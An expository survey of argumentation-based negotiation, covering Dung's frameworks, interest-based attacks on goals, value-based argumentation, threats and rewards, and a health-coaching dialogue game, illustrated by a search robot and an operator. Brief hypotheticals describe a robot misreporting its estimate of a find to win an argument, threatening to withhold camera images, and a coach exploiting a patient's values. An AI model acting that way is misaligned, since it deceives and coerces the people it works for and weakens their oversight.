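# Negotiating an agent's goals by argument: dialogue between people and autonomous agents

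## What it means to negotiate a goal by argument

An autonomous agent is a software program or robot that chooses its own actions, and some agents also choose their own goals, within limits. When such an agent works with a person, the two may prefer different goals. They can settle the disagreement by argument. Each gives reasons for the goal it prefers and can attack the other's reasons, and either may change its mind. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have written formal models of such exchanges, mostly under the name argumentation-based negotiation, in which the parties exchange reasons as well as offers.

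In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a search robot into a damaged office building and tells it to search the east wing. The robot proposes the stairwell instead, because its microphone has picked up knocking there. The operator objects that the stairs may not bear the robot's weight, and that a collapse would block the rescue crew's way out. They settle on a ground-floor storeroom that neither had in mind at the start. It shares a wall with the stairwell, so the robot can listen for the knocking without climbing the stairs.

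If the operator had simply given a command, the robot would have searched the east wing, and nobody would have heard about the knocking unless the operator thought to ask. If the robot could propose plans but the operator could only approve or refuse them, the robot would propose the stairwell, the operator would refuse, and the robot would learn very little. The operator might object to the stairs, the delay, or leaving the east wing at all, so the robot would have to guess what to propose next. When the two exchange reasons, the robot can use the worry about weight to rule out some places and keep others open. This assumes that the operator's objection can change the plan. That property is called contestability, which means that a person can challenge a system's reasons and thereby change its decision.

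*Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point with a labour dispute. A union rejects an offer that includes a modified pension plan because the offer leaves working hours unchanged. Management hears only the rejection, not the reason, so it designs another pension plan. Reasons can also change what a party wants. A buyer may prefer one make of car because they believe it is safer, and will stop preferring it if they learn that it isn't. In most bargaining models that use only offers, each party's preferences are complete before the negotiation starts and don't change during it.

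### Goals and goal adoption

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, begin with an agent's desires, which may contradict one another, such as earning money today and going on holiday. The agent's goals are a consistent subset of those desires, and some matter more to it than others. These goals lead it to plan, and planning produces intentions. Some intentions concern actions the agent can carry out itself. Others concern states of affairs that it needs somebody else to bring about, which gives it a motive to argue.

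Goals also form a hierarchy, in which a supergoal is the purpose a goal serves and a subgoal is a step needed to reach the goal. In the damaged building, finding survivors is the supergoal, searching the storeroom is the goal, and crossing the lobby is a subgoal. The operator and the robot could agree on searching the storeroom because they shared the supergoal and disagreed about how to achieve it. Interest-based negotiation is argumentation-based negotiation in which the parties discuss the supergoals behind their demands.

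Goal adoption is the step in which a party takes on a goal that it will then act to achieve. In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (1998), Parsons, Sierra and Jennings treat this step as part of autonomy, in that autonomous software decides for itself which goals to adopt and how to achieve them. Nobody else can simply set such an agent's goals, so anyone who wants it to act has to persuade it.

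Early models differ on what must happen between an agent hearing an argument for a goal and adopting that goal. For Kraus and colleagues, a message changes nothing in the receiver until the receiver has evaluated it, partly because the sender may be lying. Parsons and colleagues adopt a simpler rule for the purposes of their paper, in which an agent accepts a proposal unless it can build an argument against it. This rule is fairly harmless when both sides argue equally well, but if one side argues much better, the weaker side will accept whatever it cannot rebut.

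### Arguments and attacks

An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, which here is usually that somebody should adopt a goal. The robot's premises are that someone is knocking in the stairwell and that a person who knocks probably needs rescue, and its conclusion is that it should search there. The operator's point about the weak stairs is a rebuttal, an attack on the conclusion. If the operator had replied that the noise was only a heating pipe, that would have been undermining, an attack on a premise. A rebuttal can succeed even when every premise is true. After a premise is undermined, the robot can still look for other grounds for the same goal.

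Vocabulary varies between papers. Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, use both words this way and keep "undercutting" for an attack on the inference from premises to conclusion. Parsons and colleagues use "undercut" more broadly, for an attack on any step by which the other side reached its conclusion.

When arguments attack one another, somebody has to work out which of them to accept. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides the usual tool, the argumentation framework. It is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs; (x, y) means x attacks y. Suppose the operator answers the robot's original case for the stairwell (C) by blaming the heating pipe (B), and the robot replies that the heating has been off since the day before (A). Then AR = {A, B, C} and attacks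 = {(A, B), (B, C)}.

In Dung's theory an argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every one of its attackers. Write F(S) for all the arguments that pass this test, and begin with the empty set:

- F(∅) = {A}. The empty set attacks nothing, so only an argument without attackers can pass.
- F({A}) = {A, C}. The sole attacker of C is B, and A attacks B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing new enters, so the procedure stops.

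Dung calls the result the grounded extension. The case for the stairwell stands because A defeats B, the argument that attacked it. Dung set out to formalise an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

Two goals can also conflict. One robot cannot search the stairwell and the east wing at the same time, so the argument for each attacks the argument for the other. Because both arguments are attacked, the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a less strict standard, the preferred extension. This is a set of arguments that do not attack one another, that together counter every attack on a member, and that are not contained in any larger such set. Here there are two preferred extensions, one for each goal. To choose between them, the parties need something from outside the framework, perhaps a ranking of the goals or a new option such as the storeroom.

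Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, work through the same three-argument chain and get the same result, but they warn against treating the method as a complete account of argument. The calculation uses only the pattern of attacks, so the result is still {A, C} even if the robot is mistaken about the heating or has made it up.

### Rules for the exchange

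A dialogue game is a formal set of rules for who may say what, when, and with what effect. It governs how the parties put forward the arguments that a framework then sorts. Each type of move is called a locution; typical ones are propose, challenge and accept. *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations* (McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues, 2002) divides the rules by function. Some govern how a dialogue begins and ends, and some list the permitted locutions. Combination rules specify when each locution may be used; one might forbid a party to assert a claim and later its opposite without first withdrawing the claim. Commitment rules specify what a speaker becomes committed to by using a locution.

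Those commitments go into a commitment store, a public record kept for each party. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who insisted in 1970 that speakers need not believe what they commit to in a dialogue. When the robot asserts that the heating is off, the claim enters its store, and under typical rules the robot must defend the claim if the operator challenges it. A transcript would record the same words but create no duty to defend them, which is why Rahwan and colleagues distinguish a commitment store from a message history. A store can also hold promises to act, such as the robot's promise to go to the storeroom.

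McBurney and colleagues wrote their rules entirely in terms of observable moves because nobody can conclusively verify what an agent believes. A clever enough agent can always fake sincerity. These rules can expose an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that misleads consistently.

### Kinds of dialogue

In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues by how they start, what they are meant to achieve and what each participant wants. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the scheme, which is outlined below.

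| Type | Starting situation | Aim of the dialogue | Aim of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by words | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best out of it for oneself |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | More knowledge, and agreement on it | Find a proof or destroy one |
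| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One person's ignorance | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Antagonism | A provisional accommodation | Strike the other party and win before onlookers |

Walton points out that these are normative models, and real conversations need not match any of them exactly. Later writers have added to the list. Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, give eleven types, including the command, where one party tells the other what to do.

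Settling a goal usually involves more than one of the dialogue types in the table. The operator and the robot need to decide what to do next, so their exchange is a deliberation. They also disagree about the source of the knocking, and each tries to persuade the other. Their interests hardly conflict. But a patient who wants free evenings and a health coach that proposes a run every night will also have to negotiate, because the patient would have to give up some of that free time.

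Parsons and colleagues found the same mixture in their worked example. One agent wants to hang a picture and asks another for its nail, but the other refuses because it needs the nail to hang a mirror. The first then explains that a mirror can also hang from a screw, and offers to supply the screw and a screwdriver. The second gives up the nail, and both get what they wanted, which they could not have done by bargaining over the nail alone. Parsons and colleagues describe the whole exchange as a deliberation. It becomes a negotiation because there is only one nail, and it proceeds by persuasion, which works here because the agents give each other information.

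Changing the type of dialogue partway through can be sensible. Walton and Macagno cite a builder who wants foundations two feet deep and an owner who expects five. The builder argues that the owner owes a concession after getting their way over the roof girders. The owner declines to trade and asks what the safety standards require. Walton and Macagno accept a shift like this because it helps the original negotiation. They treat it as a fallacy when one party changes the type of dialogue to pursue an end the other has not agreed to. An agent that joins a shared decision and then argues only to win would fit that description.

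### Where the field came from

The models grew out of work on programs that had to deal with other programs. An early one was PERSUADER, a labour negotiation system that Sycara (1990) used in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* to model how argument changes negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. In 1998 Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik wrote about self-interested agents, such as robots prospecting for different minerals on Mars, that cannot count on one another's cooperation. They considered argument essential when such agents know too little about each other or their surroundings, and thought it may also help an agent that lacks the time or ability to draw a conclusion unaided. Parsons and colleagues called proposals and counter-proposals alone "bald statements of what agents want", and suggested that agents that add an explanation are likely to reach agreement sooner. They had a formal model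 and the example of the nail, but had not yet built a general implementation.

### Two questions for the evidence

Kraus and colleagues took their six types of argument from human negotiation, partly because they wanted agents that could negotiate with humans. Four years later, McBurney and colleagues explicitly limited their protocol to exchanges between automated agents, and in 2024 Castagna and colleagues wrote that researchers had only recently begun to combine chatbots with formal models of argument. A proof that two programs will agree is weak evidence of how an operator or a patient will respond, since a person may become impatient, miss the point, or see something the designer never encoded.

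An agent that argues too well may need to be restrained. The six types of argument include threats as well as promises of reward and appeals to the listener's own interest. When one Mars robot refuses to lend its camera, another threatens to smash the lens. In the example of the nail, the second agent believes what it hears about screws because a rule of trust in the model adds the claim to its beliefs. McBurney and colleagues likewise assume that participants take one another's statements at face value. Designers can make that assumption for programs they control, but the operator in the damaged building may have no way of checking whether the heating is off, and only seconds to think of an objection.

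## Theory: how a goal is argued for and attacked

To object to a proposed goal, a person has to challenge something the goal depends on. The operator in the damaged building could question whether anyone is knocking, whether the robot can get up the stairs, or whether going there would help anybody. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) sets out what supports a goal and how an opponent can attack each part of that support. The paper describes this as the first formal account of interest-based negotiation.

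The main example is the sale of a used car. The buyer offers $10,000 for a station wagon and the seller refuses. She asks what he wants the wagon for, and he says he needs a big car. She tells him modern sedans are big enough too, and he buys a sedan for $10,000. Haggling over the wagon's price could not have produced that deal, because the seller would never have learned that a sedan would do.

### How goals differ from beliefs

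Most earlier formal work on argument dealt with beliefs, often in law or medical diagnosis, where the parties want to establish what is true. Rahwan and colleagues argue that goals need different treatment. Anyone can in principle check a belief against the world, but a goal doesn't have to match any fact. An opponent may show that a goal is pointless, unsupported or out of reach, but not that it is false. Someone looking at a red car can't sensibly believe it is green, but a buyer can keep wanting a green car whatever the seller says, because taste in colours is personal. The model therefore lets a party reject an argument on taste alone, which also helps protect a person facing a skilled arguer.

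Goals also differ from beliefs in how they are linked to their support. Premises can imply a belief, but one goal never implies another. It can only help to achieve it, and an opponent can dispute whether it does. In the arguments about belief that Rahwan and colleagues consider, both sides accept the rules of inference, so nobody disputes the step from premises to conclusion. Both subgoals and supergoals can support a goal. Someone who wants a ticket to Sydney may have to give up that goal because they lack the money (a problem with a subgoal) or because they no longer have any reason to be in Sydney (a problem with the supergoal).

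Finally, the same reasons can support two incompatible goals. A traveller who wants a low fare and good service may have equally good grounds for flying with Emirates and with Qantas. These goals are alternatives, whereas contradictory beliefs drawn from identical premises would indicate a mistake. The usual aim in arguing about a goal is to get the other party to adopt an alternative. A travel agent who prefers Qantas can mention a drawback of Emirates, offer a cheap upgrade on Qantas, or correct a mistake about the price. All three arguments could be sound even if the agent makes them to earn a higher commission.

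### What supports a goal

Rahwan and colleagues write an argument for a goal g as ⟨(SuperG, B, SubG) : g⟩, where SuperG is the set of supergoals that g serves, B is a set of beliefs that justify it, and SubG is a set of subgoals that would achieve it. Four relations connect these parts:

- justify(B, g): the beliefs in B give a reason to adopt g.
- achieve(SubG, g): achieving everything in SubG is enough to achieve g.
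- instr(g, g′): g is instrumental to g′, meaning that it contributes to achieving g′.
- conflict(g, g′): nobody can achieve g and g′ together.

Their example is an academic who wants to go to Sydney. The supergoal is to present a paper, the justifying belief is that Sydney is hosting a conference, and the subgoals are to buy a ticket and arrange accommodation.

Being instrumental is a weaker relation than achieving. The trip alone will not get the paper presented, since the academic also has to prepare slides and pay a fee. The trip is also unnecessary if there is another conference in Perth. Formally, a goal is instrumental to a supergoal if it belongs to a plan that achieves the supergoal, or to a plan for an intermediate goal that is itself instrumental. Justification is stronger than a condition, because a justifying belief helps to make the agent adopt a goal, whereas a condition's failure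 makes the agent drop a goal it already had.

The full definition has a fourth part, the agent's role. A travel agent wants to sell flights because that is the job, and a parent may tell a child to be quiet with no justification other than being the parent. Rahwan and colleagues leave roles out of the rest of their analysis because a proper treatment would need formal definitions of power and rights.

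### Eight ways to attack a goal

Each part of the support is open to attack, as are the links between them.

| Part attacked | What the opponent claims | In the Sydney example | Effect if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A justifying belief is false: ¬b | The organisers have cancelled the conference | The agent drops the goal unless it has another justification |
| Beliefs | The beliefs do not justify the goal: ¬justify(B, g) | A conference is not reason enough to travel | The agent drops the goal unless it has another justification |
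| Beliefs | Some of the same beliefs justify a conflicting goal: justify(B′, g′) | The conference is also a reason to help students prepare their talks | The agent ranks the two goals and drops the less important one |
| Subgoals | A subgoal is unachievable: ¬p | There is no money for a ticket | The agent finds another way to achieve the subgoal, or drops the goal |
| Subgoals | The subgoals are not enough: ¬achieve(SubG, g) | Getting to Sydney takes more than a ticket and a room | The agent finds another plan or drops the goal |
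| Subgoals | Part of the plan prevents another goal | The ticket uses up the money for the conference proceedings | The agent ranks the conflicting goals, or finds a plan that avoids the clash |
| Supergoals | The goal does not serve the supergoal: ¬instr(g, g′) | Going to Sydney does not help to present the paper | The agent shows a plan that connects the two, or the goal loses support and may fall |
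| Supergoals | Another plan, without g, achieves the supergoal | The academic could present the paper in Perth | The agent compares the plans and may replace the goal |

Denying a belief that justifies a goal is undermining in the ordinary sense, although Rahwan and colleagues call it undercutting. The parties can settle it like any other dispute about facts. Denying a link or a subgoal removes a support for the goal, so the agent has to find another or give the goal up. An opponent can also propose a rival goal or plan, even if nothing in the original argument is wrong. The agent then has to compare the alternatives and may end up with a different goal.

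An opponent who fails to defeat a goal can attack its supergoal in the same ways, and then the supergoal above that, until they reach a goal the agent holds for its own sake. The car seller, instead of mentioning sedans, could have asked why the buyer wanted a big car and learned that he has a big family. She can't easily dispute the size of his family, but she might say that he is young and that a small car suits a young man better. If he accepts this, he has one less reason to want the wagon. In the model, her remark about his age has the same standing as her information about sedans, though only the information helps him get what he came for.

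In both versions the buyer has to reveal his reasons before the seller can use them. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that a party may do better by hiding its motives, as bidders do in auctions. They think revealing them can help when the parties know little about each other or about what is available. A person dealing with a well-informed agent is often in that position, and also has the most to lose if the agent uses the information against them.

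### What the model leaves open

Three of the eight attacks end in a comparison, but Rahwan and colleagues do not specify how the agent makes it. They assume that the agent weighs the worth of its goals against the cost of its plans and adopts the goals with the strongest support. They suggest one possible mechanism for selecting goals, influence diagrams, which are networks that represent how uncertain factors affect a decision.

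The model also has no test for whether a belief justifies a goal. No observation could establish that a conference in Sydney is a good enough reason to go there. Rahwan and colleagues say that social relations should determine whether it is. A head of department can refuse the justification, or insist that the conference accept a paper first. In the locutions they sketch for such dialogues, a party challenged on a claim about a link can answer only by asserting authority. But authority comes from roles, which they left out of the model, so these disputes end in an appeal to something undefined. In the damaged building, the operator presumably decides. It is less clear who decides when a hospital's health coach tells a patient that a blood-pressure reading justifies a nightly run. The patient may give way because the coach seems to speak for a doctor.

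### The robot's choice in numbers

A simple rule can stand in for the black box. In a hypothetical version of the search, the stairs are sound and finding a survivor is worth 10 points. For each option, the robot multiplies 10 by the chance of finding a survivor and subtracts a penalty for the search, also in points.

| Option | Chance of a find | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell, as first proposed | 0.6 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
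| East wing | 0.4 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Stairwell, after the operator's objection | 0.6 | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Look from the landing | 0.5 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The operator has told the robot to search the east wing. The robot replies that searching the stairwell would serve the same supergoal, finding survivors, and has a net value of 5, compared with 2 for the east wing. The robot thus attacks the operator's goal by offering another plan for the supergoal, as in the example of the conference in Perth.

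The operator then shows that the battery will not last for the whole climb, which attacks the subgoal of reaching the top floor. The robot can still get there if it comes down halfway to recharge, but the extra trip raises the cost from 1 to 5. Searching the stairwell is still achievable, but its net value falls to 1, below the east wing's 2. Rahwan and colleagues note in a footnote that a goal may remain achievable after an attack on a subgoal but no longer be preferred, because the replacement plan is less attractive.

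Next, the robot offers to go only as far as the first landing and look up from there. It would see less, so the chance of a find is 0.5, but the cost is only 2 and the net value is 3. The robot again offers another plan for the supergoal, this time against the east wing, and the operator agrees.

The robot had no reason to suggest the landing at the start, when the full climb was worth 5. The landing became the best option only after the operator's objection. The result also depends on the robot's estimate of the chance of a find on the landing, which the operator cannot easily check. At a cost of 2, the landing beats the east wing only if that chance is above 0.4. A robot that estimated 0.35 but reported 0.5 would win the argument even though its own estimate favored the east wing.

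The two might also disagree about the value of a find, set here at 10. Compared with the landing, the full climb adds 0.1 to the chance of a find and 3 to the cost, so it becomes the best option again if a find is worth more than 30. An operator who valued a find that highly would send the robot up, and no further fact about the building would prove that valuation wrong.

### A scheme for proposing an action

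*Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) allows for that sort of disagreement by including a value in the argument. It starts from a pattern of reasoning described by Walton: an agent has a goal, an action is sufficient to achieve it, and so the agent ought to perform the action. The conclusion is provisional because an opponent can pose critical questions, which are standard challenges that the proposer must answer for the argument to stand. Walton lists four: whether there are other ways to reach the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the agent has other goals to consider, and whether the action has other consequences.

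Atkinson and colleagues object that the word "goal" covers too much here. Suppose someone in Liverpool catches a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. They might say they are going because they want to be in London by half past four, because they want to see the friend, or because friendship requires it. The more basic the reason, the more alternatives there are to taking the train. If they only want to be in London, they could drive. If they want to see the friend, they could also go straight to Heathrow Airport. If friendship is the reason, a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

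Their own scheme therefore has five parts. In circumstances R, we should perform action A, to bring about new circumstances S, which will realise goal G, which will promote value V. The robot's last proposal fits it as follows:

- R: someone is knocking in the stairwell, and the battery is low.
- A: the robot should look up from the first landing.
- S: its camera will then cover the flight above.
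- G: the robot will locate the person who is knocking.
- V: this promotes saving life.

A value in this sense is a social purpose such as safety or friendship. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish it from a supergoal because two people can want the same goal for the sake of different values.

The five parts give rise to sixteen critical questions, which Atkinson and colleagues sort by how a dispute over them could be resolved. Four concern what is true, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated result. The parties can investigate these or ask someone whose knowledge they both trust. Seven concern what is best, such as whether another action would serve the same goal or value, whether the action has a side effect that harms some value, and whether it rules out something better. The answers depend on the parties' preferences. The other five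 concern representation, or the language and logic the parties use, and should be easy to settle once both sides mean the same things by their words.

One of those five is whether the value is worth promoting at all. It seems out of place there, because a patient who doesn't think losing weight is worth the trouble has not misunderstood the health coach.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* lists a seventeenth question, added later, about whether other parties could act in a way that changes the result. This question would matter in the damaged building if the rescue crew were moving rubble while the robot searched. Many of the other questions match the attacks that Rahwan and colleagues describe, but the value and the explicit attention to side effects are new.

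Atkinson and colleagues also wrote a program that used the scheme to let two people argue by choosing moves. They concluded that casual users would struggle, because they would have to know the theory to pick the right move. They then built Parmenides, a web forum for public debate, where each user goes through the case for an action step by step and says where they disagree. Both programs only structured what people had to say, without arguing for anything themselves.

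*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) comes closer to an exchange between a person and an agent. Its system generates arguments for a plan and lets the user question the plan's actions, the states they lead to and the goals they achieve. The worked example is a puzzle with three blocks. The argument for a goal explains how an action achieves it, but not why anyone should want it. An objection succeeds only if the planner's model of the problem supports it. If the operator knew that the stairs were weak but the model didn't include this, an objection based on it would fail. The user can get an explanation this way, but that isn't enough for contestability.

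### When the parties agree on the facts

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides accept that each policy would have its intended effect and that equality and enterprise are good, but they disagree about which matters more.

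Bench-Capon adds values to Dung's argumentation framework. Each argument promotes one value, and each audience is a ranking of the values. An argument defeats another that it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. In Dung's framework every attack succeeds, but here an audience can accept an argument and still disregard its attack on an argument whose value ranks higher. Arguments about facts promote the value of truth, which every audience must rank first so that people can't reject a fact because they prefer some other value.

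A ranking can break a deadlock between two conflicting goals. Suppose one argument supports the full climb, to save whoever is upstairs, and another opposes it, because a robot with a flat battery would block the crew's way out. Each attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions. If the operator ranks the crew's safety first, the argument for climbing cannot defeat the argument against it, and only the argument against climbing stands. The opposite ranking gives the opposite result. Bench-Capon shows that every audience has exactly one preferred extension, and that it is non-empty, as long as no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. If both arguments were about the crew's safety, a ranking could not break the deadlock.

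Atkinson and colleagues work through a longer case, in which three software agents, Jay, Kay and El, discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay suggests doing nothing, which is cheap. Jay replies that blood tests rule that out, and proposes aspirin. Kay objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause dangerous acidity. Jay then proposes clopidogrel, another drug against clotting, which is expensive. Whether the objection to its price succeeds depends on how safety and cost are ranked. If safety comes first, the objection fails and clopidogrel stands; otherwise it succeeds and no option is left.

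El then reports that a drug to control stomach acid is available. Kay's objection to aspirin had assumed there was no such drug, so aspirin becomes acceptable again, whichever value comes first. This new fact makes it unnecessary to agree on values. But the result depends on accepting El as the authority on which of the two drugs is preferable, so this account needs authority as well.

The type of dialogue determines whose ranking of values counts. In persuasion, according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, it is the listener's, because people accept an argument only if it fits their own values. A persuader may have to find out what the listener cares about most and choose arguments to suit. If no suitable argument is available, the persuader has to try to change the listener's ranking first. In deliberation, neither party can impose a ranking, and they look for one that everyone can accept. A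 health coach that knows how a patient ranks comfort, health and time with family could use this knowledge to find a goal that suits the patient, or to make its own preferred goal look suitable.

A ranking of values is cruder than the numbers in the robot's case. Once the operator puts life above equipment, no argument about equipment can defeat an argument about life, even if the robot would certainly break and the chance of finding anyone were one in a thousand. Atkinson and colleagues give their agents a number between −1 and 1 for how far an outcome promotes or harms a value, but only the sign determines whether an argument arises. Bench-Capon's model also assumes that each argument promotes a single value, though looking from the landing would serve both the rescue and the battery. *Preference-based argumentation* extends the model to arguments that promote several values.

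Atkinson and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle, who held that people usually arrive at their preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than having them beforehand. An operator may never have considered how much risk to the crew is acceptable to save a possible survivor until the robot proposes the stairs. An agent that asks for the operator's ranking at the start may get an answer the operator would soon revise.

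### Threats, rewards and appeals

The arguments so far rely on reasons that existed before the speaker mentioned them, such as the operator's point that the battery was low. A speaker who makes a threat or promises a reward creates a new reason by committing to do something to or for the listener. The other four types of argument that Kraus and colleagues describe are appeals to a past promise, to the listener's own past conduct, to what others do, and to self-interest.

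Amgoud and Prade define these types logically in *Generation and evaluation of different types of arguments in negotiation*. An ordinary explanatory argument is a pair ⟨H, h⟩, in which the premises H imply the conclusion h. A threat is a triple ⟨H, h, φ⟩, in which h is what the speaker wants, φ is something the speaker believes the listener wants, and H implies that without h the listener will not get φ. In a reward, H implies that with h the listener will get φ. The force of a threat or reward is the lower of two numbers: the certainty of the beliefs in H and the priority of φ. Suppose a boss threatens a worker with overtime unless the work is finished. If the boss is certain of being able to impose it (1), and avoiding overtime has a priority of 0.7 for the worker, the threat has a force of 0.7. *Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue* (Amgoud and Prade, 2006)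 also covers threats and rewards.

Most appeals are ordinary reasons. In one example, a worker refuses overtime for fear of breaking the law, and the employer replies that a colleague works overtime without any legal trouble. This attacks the worker's belief that overtime leads to punishment, without changing the actual consequences of overtime. A child who reminds a parent of a promised present is also giving a reason. The exception is the appeal to self-interest, which Amgoud and Prade treat as a kind of reward.

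Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, classify statements of the form "if you do this, that will happen" by whether the consequence is good or bad for the listener and whether the speaker would bring it about. A statement with a bad consequence is a threat if the speaker would bring it about and a warning otherwise. A statement with a good consequence is a reward if the speaker would bring it about and a tip otherwise. They report that these two criteria correctly predicted 92% of people's classifications in an earlier psychological study. People can evidently tell the types apart in plain cases, though this does not show that doing so helps them resist threats.

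Software can make the distinction harder to see. An automated health coach might tell a patient that missing tonight's run will end a 30-day streak. That sounds like a warning, but the company that built the coach decided what counts as a streak and when it ends.

A threat can change a ranking just as a good objection can. After the operator's point about the battery, the east wing was worth 2 and the full climb 1. Suppose that instead of offering the landing, the robot had threatened to withhold its camera pictures if sent to the east wing, and the operator counted this as a loss of 2. The east wing would then be worth 0, so the operator would do better to accept the climb. The robot would have got its original goal accepted without answering the objection, and neither party would have learned anything about the building.

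The operator could still rebut the threat, for instance by showing that the robot cannot switch off its camera, because Amgoud and Prade's framework lets an explanatory argument defeat a threat. Amgoud and colleagues add that a threat is strong only if the speaker controls the punishment, would not suffer from carrying it out, and keeps it in proportion. They cite an experiment on threats to a child who might tell a younger brother that Santa does not exist. Threatening to ground the child was more effective than threatening to return all the presents to the store. Proportion seems to matter less for rewards, since a promise of $100 for good behaviour was as credible as a promise of a cartoon.

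These conditions concern whether a threat is believable and likely to work, not whether the speaker should make it. An agent that controls something a person needs could meet them all, so a designer who wants the agent to rely on reasons would have to exclude threats from its permitted moves.

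## Theory: dialogue games that end in an agreed goal

To settle on a goal, the parties need to know how to attack one, but they also need a dialogue game whose rules include a test for agreement. Most games for agents are designed for software on both sides, but Snaith, De Franco and colleagues (2018), in *A dialogue game for multi-party goal-setting in health coaching*, designed one in which a patient and several virtual health coaches settle on a goal for the patient.

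One dialogue game for health coaching is based on the idea that a health goal works only if the patient understands and agrees to it. Its moves come from simulated consultations, in which real health professionals advised an actor playing a patient. In one of these the patient, Kate, is on a low-carb diet and suspects the coaches of trying to get her off it. A diet coach suggests other carbohydrates, such as wholemeal bread, beans and pulses, and Kate says she would try the beans and pulses. In another consultation the patient eats two chocolate bars a day. The diet coach hints that she should break the habit, and the general practitioner objects that this seems harsh. So the game had to let a patient adopt a changed version of a suggested goal, and let a coach side with the patient against a colleague.

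### A game for a patient and several coaches

The lead coach is the coach with the expertise closest to the problem. The patient has one commitment store and all the coaches share another, because the coaches must eventually agree on a goal, even if they argue about it first. In the table, g is a goal, g′ a replacement for it, and r a reason.

| Locution | Who may use it | Effect on the stores |
|---|---|---|
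| Propose(g) | Lead coach | Adds g to the coaches' store |
| Justify(g, r) | Any coach | Adds r, and the link r → g, to the coaches' store |
| Challenge(g) | Any coach | Removes g from the coaches' store |
| Revise(g, g′) | Any coach | Replaces g with g′ in the coaches' store |
| Accept(g) | Any coach, for a goal the patient has put forward | Adds g to the coaches' store |
| Accept(g) | Patient | Adds g to the patient's store |
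| Revise(g, g′) | Patient | Adds g′ to the patient's store |
| Unsure(g) | Patient | None |

The game opens when the lead coach proposes a goal. The patient can accept it, which ends the dialogue, or say they are unsure. If the patient is unsure, the coach who proposed the goal can justify it, or another coach can challenge it. A coach who is challenged can justify or revise the goal. After a justification, the patient can accept or revise the goal, and another coach can revise the goal or challenge the reason. After a coach revises a goal, the patient can accept the new version or say they are unsure, and another coach can challenge it. When the patient revises a goal, any coach can accept the result or revise it again.

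The dialogue can stop at any point. The parties have then agreed on a goal if and only if it is in both stores.

### From no snacks to apples

The trace below is based on an example that Snaith and colleagues put together from their consultations. The reason r is that healthy snacks are still tasty and filling.

| Move | Speaker | Locution | Coaches' store | Patient's store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
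| 1 | Lead coach | Propose(no snacks) | no snacks | empty |
| 2 | Patient | Unsure(no snacks) | no snacks | empty |
| 3 | Second coach | Challenge(no snacks) | empty | empty |
| 4 | Lead coach | Revise(no snacks, healthy snacks) | healthy snacks | empty |
| 5 | Patient | Unsure(healthy snacks) | healthy snacks | empty |
| 6 | Lead coach | Justify(healthy snacks, r) | healthy snacks; r; r → healthy snacks | empty |
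| 7 | Patient | Revise(healthy snacks, apples) | healthy snacks; r; r → healthy snacks | apples |
| 8 | Second coach | Accept(apples) | healthy snacks; r; r → healthy snacks; apples | apples |

Apples are now in both stores, so the parties have agreed on a goal that nobody mentioned at the start. "Healthy snacks" stays in the coaches' store because a patient's revision removes nothing from that store. It does not count as agreed, because it never entered the patient's store.

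The stores do not always match what an onlooker would call agreement. Suppose that at move 4 the lead coach had justified "no snacks" instead of revising it, and the patient had then accepted it. The second coach's challenge had removed the goal from the coaches' store, and a justification puts back only the reason and the link. "No snacks" would therefore be in the patient's store alone, and the parties would not count as having agreed. Counting whatever follows from a store's contents would fix this, but then a goal that one coach had justified and another had replaced would still count as the coaches' own, since its reason and link would remain.

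### What the patient cannot do

The patient has no move to reject a goal. The closest move is Unsure, which changes neither store. Snaith and colleagues left outright rejection for later work. It would open a separate exchange in which the coaches ask for the patient's reasons and, if appropriate, try to change the patient's mind.

The patient cannot give a reason either, because only coaches can use Justify. A patient who is allergic to nuts could revise "nuts" to "apples", but the record would not include the allergy, so a coach might suggest nuts again the following week.

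A patient may revise a goal only after a coach has justified it, so at move 5 the patient could not yet have suggested apples. If the second coach had challenged "healthy snacks" as well, and the lead coach had revised it to "one snack a day", the patient would again have had only Accept and Unsure to choose from. The rules allow the coaches to go on like this. After a justification, both the patient and the other coaches have legal moves, and the rules don't set who goes first. Snaith and colleagues leave that to the software that runs the game, and suggest that a coach might wait until the patient has had a chance to speak.

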